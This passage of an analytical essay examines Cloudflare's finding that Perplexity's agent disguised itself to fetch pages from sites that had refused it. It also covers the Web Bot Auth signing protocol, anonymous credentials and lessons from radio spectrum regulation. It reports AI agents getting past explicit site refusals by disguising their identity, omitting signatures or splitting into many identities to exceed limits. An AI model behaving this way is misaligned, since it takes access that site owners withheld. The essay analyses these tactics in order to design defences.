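Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that prohibited all bots. Almost nobody else knew those sites existed, so Cloudflare was unlikely to blame the wrong party.

The evidence for the daily total is weaker. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to identify the disguised traffic, but didn't publish its logs or a rate of false matches. If its method recognised BrowserBase's browsers but couldn't tell when Perplexity was using them, it would have counted every other customer's requests too. That mistake is plausible because rented browsers like these usually look like ordinary human visitors, according to TollBit, which sells tools to publishers.

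Perplexity's figure of 45,000 comes from its own records, and its reply did not rebut the main accusation. Daring Fireball (2025) pointed out that the reply did not explain why Perplexity would adopt a generic browser identity when a site refused its declared one. Fast Company Middle East observed that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. Using a browser rented from another company also doesn't change who requested the page.

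The test does fit Perplexity's claim that its agents act for users. A crawler could not have found the hidden sites by following links, so Perplexity presumably fetched them because Cloudflare's staff asked about them. A year earlier, *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (Kozak, 2024) had suggested that the robots.txt standard should clarify whether "crawler" covers such fetching. But that ambiguity affects only robots.txt. An owner who blocks Perplexity's user-driven program by name has explicitly refused it, however "crawler" is defined, and Perplexity evades that refusal if it disguises the program.

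Server load was probably a minor part of the harm. Cloudflare saw the disguised traffic on tens of thousands of domains. If 6 million requests a day were spread evenly over 20,000 domains, each would get 300 a day, or about one every five minutes. Most site owners would care more about losing control of their content.

Later that month Cloudflare created a category of "signed agents", which act for individual users and identify themselves cryptographically. This gave Browserbase, whose traffic Perplexity said Cloudflare had misidentified, a way to identify that traffic. Browserbase's *Stealth just got a huge upgrade* (2025) announced that selected customers could now pass through Cloudflare officially.

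The rules for user-driven agents remain unsettled. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* discusses a later dispute over browsers in which an AI agent clicks and types as the user would. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way for sites to state their preferences about AI. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the group was still debating which uses those preferences should cover.

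### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth, the system behind Cloudflare's signed agents, replaces two weak forms of identification. Any program can copy the text that names a browser or bot, and internet addresses often belong to cloud companies that rent them to many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a web address it controls.
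2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign at least the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the key directory. The signature includes the time it was made and the time it expires.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a description of what the signature covers and the directory's address.
4. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
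5. The site treats the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and decides whether to answer it.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. If the directory is at the standard location on a company's domain, the domain's operator vouches for the key. The signature doesn't show who runs the agent or whether a user authorised the request. Browserbase has said that signing will let it assert the "good intentions" of its customers' agents, but a signature can't confirm those intentions.

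Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the site's name, it works for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A shorter limit leaves less time for a replay attack, which in spectrum sharing can make a compliant radio appear to have broken the rules.

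Signing could have narrowed the dispute over BrowserBase. The protocol lets an agent and a rented browser each sign the same request, with the browser's signature also covering the agent's. A site could then see which agent sent the request through the browser. But an agent that wanted to hide would omit its signature, and the site would see only the browser company's.

### From proposal to partial use

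Cloudflare proposed the system in May 2025, and the IETF approved a working group that October. IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page shows that the group planned to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026. The group did not adopt the signing protocol as a working draft until September 1, 2026, so in late 2026 the protocol was on the standards track but not yet a standard.

Companies started using it sooner. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Google signs some of its agent's requests but advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent around October 12. The security company DataDome, which noticed the change, was still seeing relatively few signed requests from Meta at the end of October, so sites needed other ways to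 recognise the rest.

### Who keeps the list

The protocol lets each site decide which signers to admit. In practice, many site owners rely on Cloudflare's lists of verified bots and signed agents. Operators must apply to join these lists. Agent Community, a group for agent developers, supports signing but criticises Cloudflare's programme as centralised and curated.

Cloudflare combines roles that radio regulators usually try to separate. In the Perplexity case, it received the complaints, ran the investigation and imposed the sanction. It also sells bot-blocking tools and, a month earlier, had begun testing a system for charging crawlers. This is a good reason to let someone else check the evidence, though it doesn't make Cloudflare's test wrong.

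Other organisations could keep competing lists. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard format for publishing an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. An operator could enter false details, as some users did in the white space databases, so whoever kept a list would still need to check the details.

Some engineers object to identifying bots at all. According to minutes published by the IETF (2025), Alissa Cooper told a working group meeting that identity was a poor proxy for how a bot behaves. Daniel Gillmor feared that signing would mainly create a fast lane for well-funded operators. Gillmor also gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks what prices a shop shows anonymous visitors. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices.

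Rescorla and Barnes propose an alternative that hides which bot is making a request. An organisation they call an anchor checks each operator against a published policy, then gives the operator's bot a credential. The bot proves to a site that it holds a valid credential from that anchor, without revealing which credential, and is allowed a limited number of requests. The site can enforce the limit but can't single out one bot for punishment or follow its visits over time. The design is at an early stage, but the IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes for it at a July meeting, the same as for the signing protocol.

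### Comparing radios with AI agents

The comparison has a sound basis because in both cases independent developers build the agents, overuse by one agent can worsen service for others, and victims struggle to work out who caused the harm. The main objection is that a receiver cannot refuse a radio signal the way a server can refuse a request. This difference changes some of the spectrum lessons a great deal and others very little.

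| Issue | Lesson from radio | Does it carry over to the web? |
|---|---|---|
| New identities | An identity must last longer than the punishment | Holds, but sites can rarely ensure it |
| Certification | Test a part of the device that its owner cannot alter | Weakens for agents on a company's servers, fails for agents on users' own machines |
| Switch-off command | The offender needs a built-in off switch | Weakens, because a site can refuse requests itself |
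| Measuring harm | Harm is hard to define and must be recorded at once | Weakens for server load, holds for content |
| Something to lose | Punishment must threaten service the agent values | Holds |
| Incumbents | Someone independent should test their complaints | Holds, but nobody has that job |
| Coordination | Limit the total as well as each agent's share | Holds |

### New names, certification and stopping an agent

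Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon its key address and set up a new one. A ban therefore costs the agent no more than a new address does. Suppose a crawler gains $5 a day from a site and can get a new domain for $10. A ban longer than two days still costs it only $10, because it will buy a new domain instead.

Sites could make an established name more valuable by restricting new ones. If a trusted agent may send 10,000 requests a day and a new one's limit rises evenly to that level over 30 days, an agent that starts again under a new name loses about 150,000 requests, as many as it would lose in a 15-day ban. Honest newcomers would lose just as many, which supports Gillmor's concern about a fast lane.

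An offender can also avoid a ban by not signing its requests. An unlicensed radio breaks the rules just by transmitting in a licensed band, but an unsigned web request is normal because people's browsers don't sign. A site that refused all unsigned requests would turn away its human readers. Sites can instead give suspicious visitors a test that people can pass. Corral and colleagues reported that the disguised traffic they attributed to Perplexity failed Cloudflare's tests, so a site can stop some agents without identifying them.

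Certification is harder to carry over to AI agents, because anyone can write an agent or change an existing one. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse, from agents that run on a user's own machine, such as OpenClaw. A company could put its agents behind a separate program that refuses to fetch blocked pages, and an auditor could test that program. This would resemble the tamper-proof limiter that Peha proposed for radios. However, a user who runs an agent on their own machine could remove such a program.

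*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that sites limit consequential actions instead, since a site may be unable to tell an agent from a customer. A shop could set a spending cap, ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase, and provide a way to undo it. This form of advance permission works even when an agent hides its identity, but it does little about agents that only read pages.

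A site can refuse an agent's requests without the agent's cooperation, whereas a spectrum jail requires a switch inside the offending radio. But the refusal applies only to that site, or to a group of sites behind the same filter, and nobody can order an agent off the whole web. Refused requests also use some capacity, so a large enough flood of them can still cause harm.

Withdrawing a compromised key can be slow. The protocol has no way to notify sites that a key is no longer valid, so the change reaches them when they refresh their saved copies of the key directory. Meunier and Major's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day. A site operator who knows about the problem can block the signer at once, but other sites may continue to accept the compromised key.

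### Measuring harm and giving agents something to lose

Load is easier to measure than interference because a server can record every request it receives. A site could block a known agent on randomly chosen days and compare its own server costs and human visits with those on other days. This adapts the on-off test for a suspected transmitter, and the site can run it without anyone's permission. The test works only if the agent does not return under a different identity on blocked days.

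The value of lost visits is harder to measure. Someone who reads an AI summary might otherwise have opened the article, or might never have looked for it. Cloudflare suggests asking whether a crawler's load is proportionate to the traffic it sends back. If two crawlers each fetch 10,000 pages, and one sends the site 1,000 readers while the other sends 10, the first returns more traffic for the same load. But the ratio does not establish how few readers a crawler can send back before it harms the site. The legal definition of harmful interference also lacks a threshold for harm.

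A spectrum jail puts a home band at risk. For a large AI company, the closest equivalent is access to the many other sites that use the same list, so losing its place on Cloudflare's list could hurt Perplexity far more than a block by one publisher. But an agent that someone creates for a single task and then discards has little to lose on any site.

Money could give such an agent something to lose. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes wallets that Cloudflare announced in August 2026, with identification optional. A site could ask for a deposit and keep it if the agent broke the rules. A non-refundable fee would charge the agent whether or not it broke them. That would be enough if the site only wanted to cover its costs, but not if it wanted to keep the agent out.

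A fee for credentials can restrain heavy use even when nobody can identify the user, but not if the fee is small. Rescorla and Barnes mention that an anchor might require a payment of $100. If each credential allowed 1,000 requests a day at a site, an operator that wanted 10,000 a day would have to pay $1,000 for ten credentials.

Penalties may also work better if the agent can tell why it received them, as the laboratory markets suggested. A site that blocks an agent could include the reason in its response, although this would also help a dishonest operator learn how the site detected the agent.

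### Site owners as incumbents, and agents that work together

Site owners are in much the same position as television stations facing white space devices. In November 2026 Cloudflare published a list of 14 problems caused by AI agents and argued that websites bear nearly all the costs, including disputed purchases and articles read without an advertisement. According to Rijo's account of the paper, much of this happens because agents stand between a site and its user, so the site's owner sees only the agent.

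Website owners have a stronger claim to protection than most radio incumbents, because they pay for the servers and often own the content. They also have reasons to exclude harmless agents. A shop may call a price-checking bot abusive because it helps customers find cheaper shops. In radio, the FCC could check such a complaint against the evidence, as it did when Marriott blocked guests' hotspots. The web has no equivalent body, and the IETF group's charter excludes tracking bots' reputations.

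Agents that work together can get around limits on individual agents. If each identity may send 60 requests a minute, an operator with 100 identities can send 6,000. Like a 3.5 GHz database, a server can add up the traffic it recognises as automated and cap the total.

The cap protects the server but doesn't ensure fair shares. Suppose 20 agents divide the available capacity equally, so each gets 5%. If one operator splits its agent into 20 identities, there are 39 in all, and that operator gets 51%. Rescorla and Barnes also warn that colluding bots could exceed their limits by visiting different sites and exchanging what they collect. No single site would have a record of the combined total.

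The opposite problem arises when many people use one agent. If an agent has 100,000 users and 50 of them abuse a site, blocking the agent also shuts out the other 99,950. Jailing every radio near an incident has the same drawback. Cloudflare now offers sites a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets them act against one account without blocking the agent's other users. The site depends on the agent's operator to keep each person's code stable, and a banned user may be able to get a new code by opening another account.
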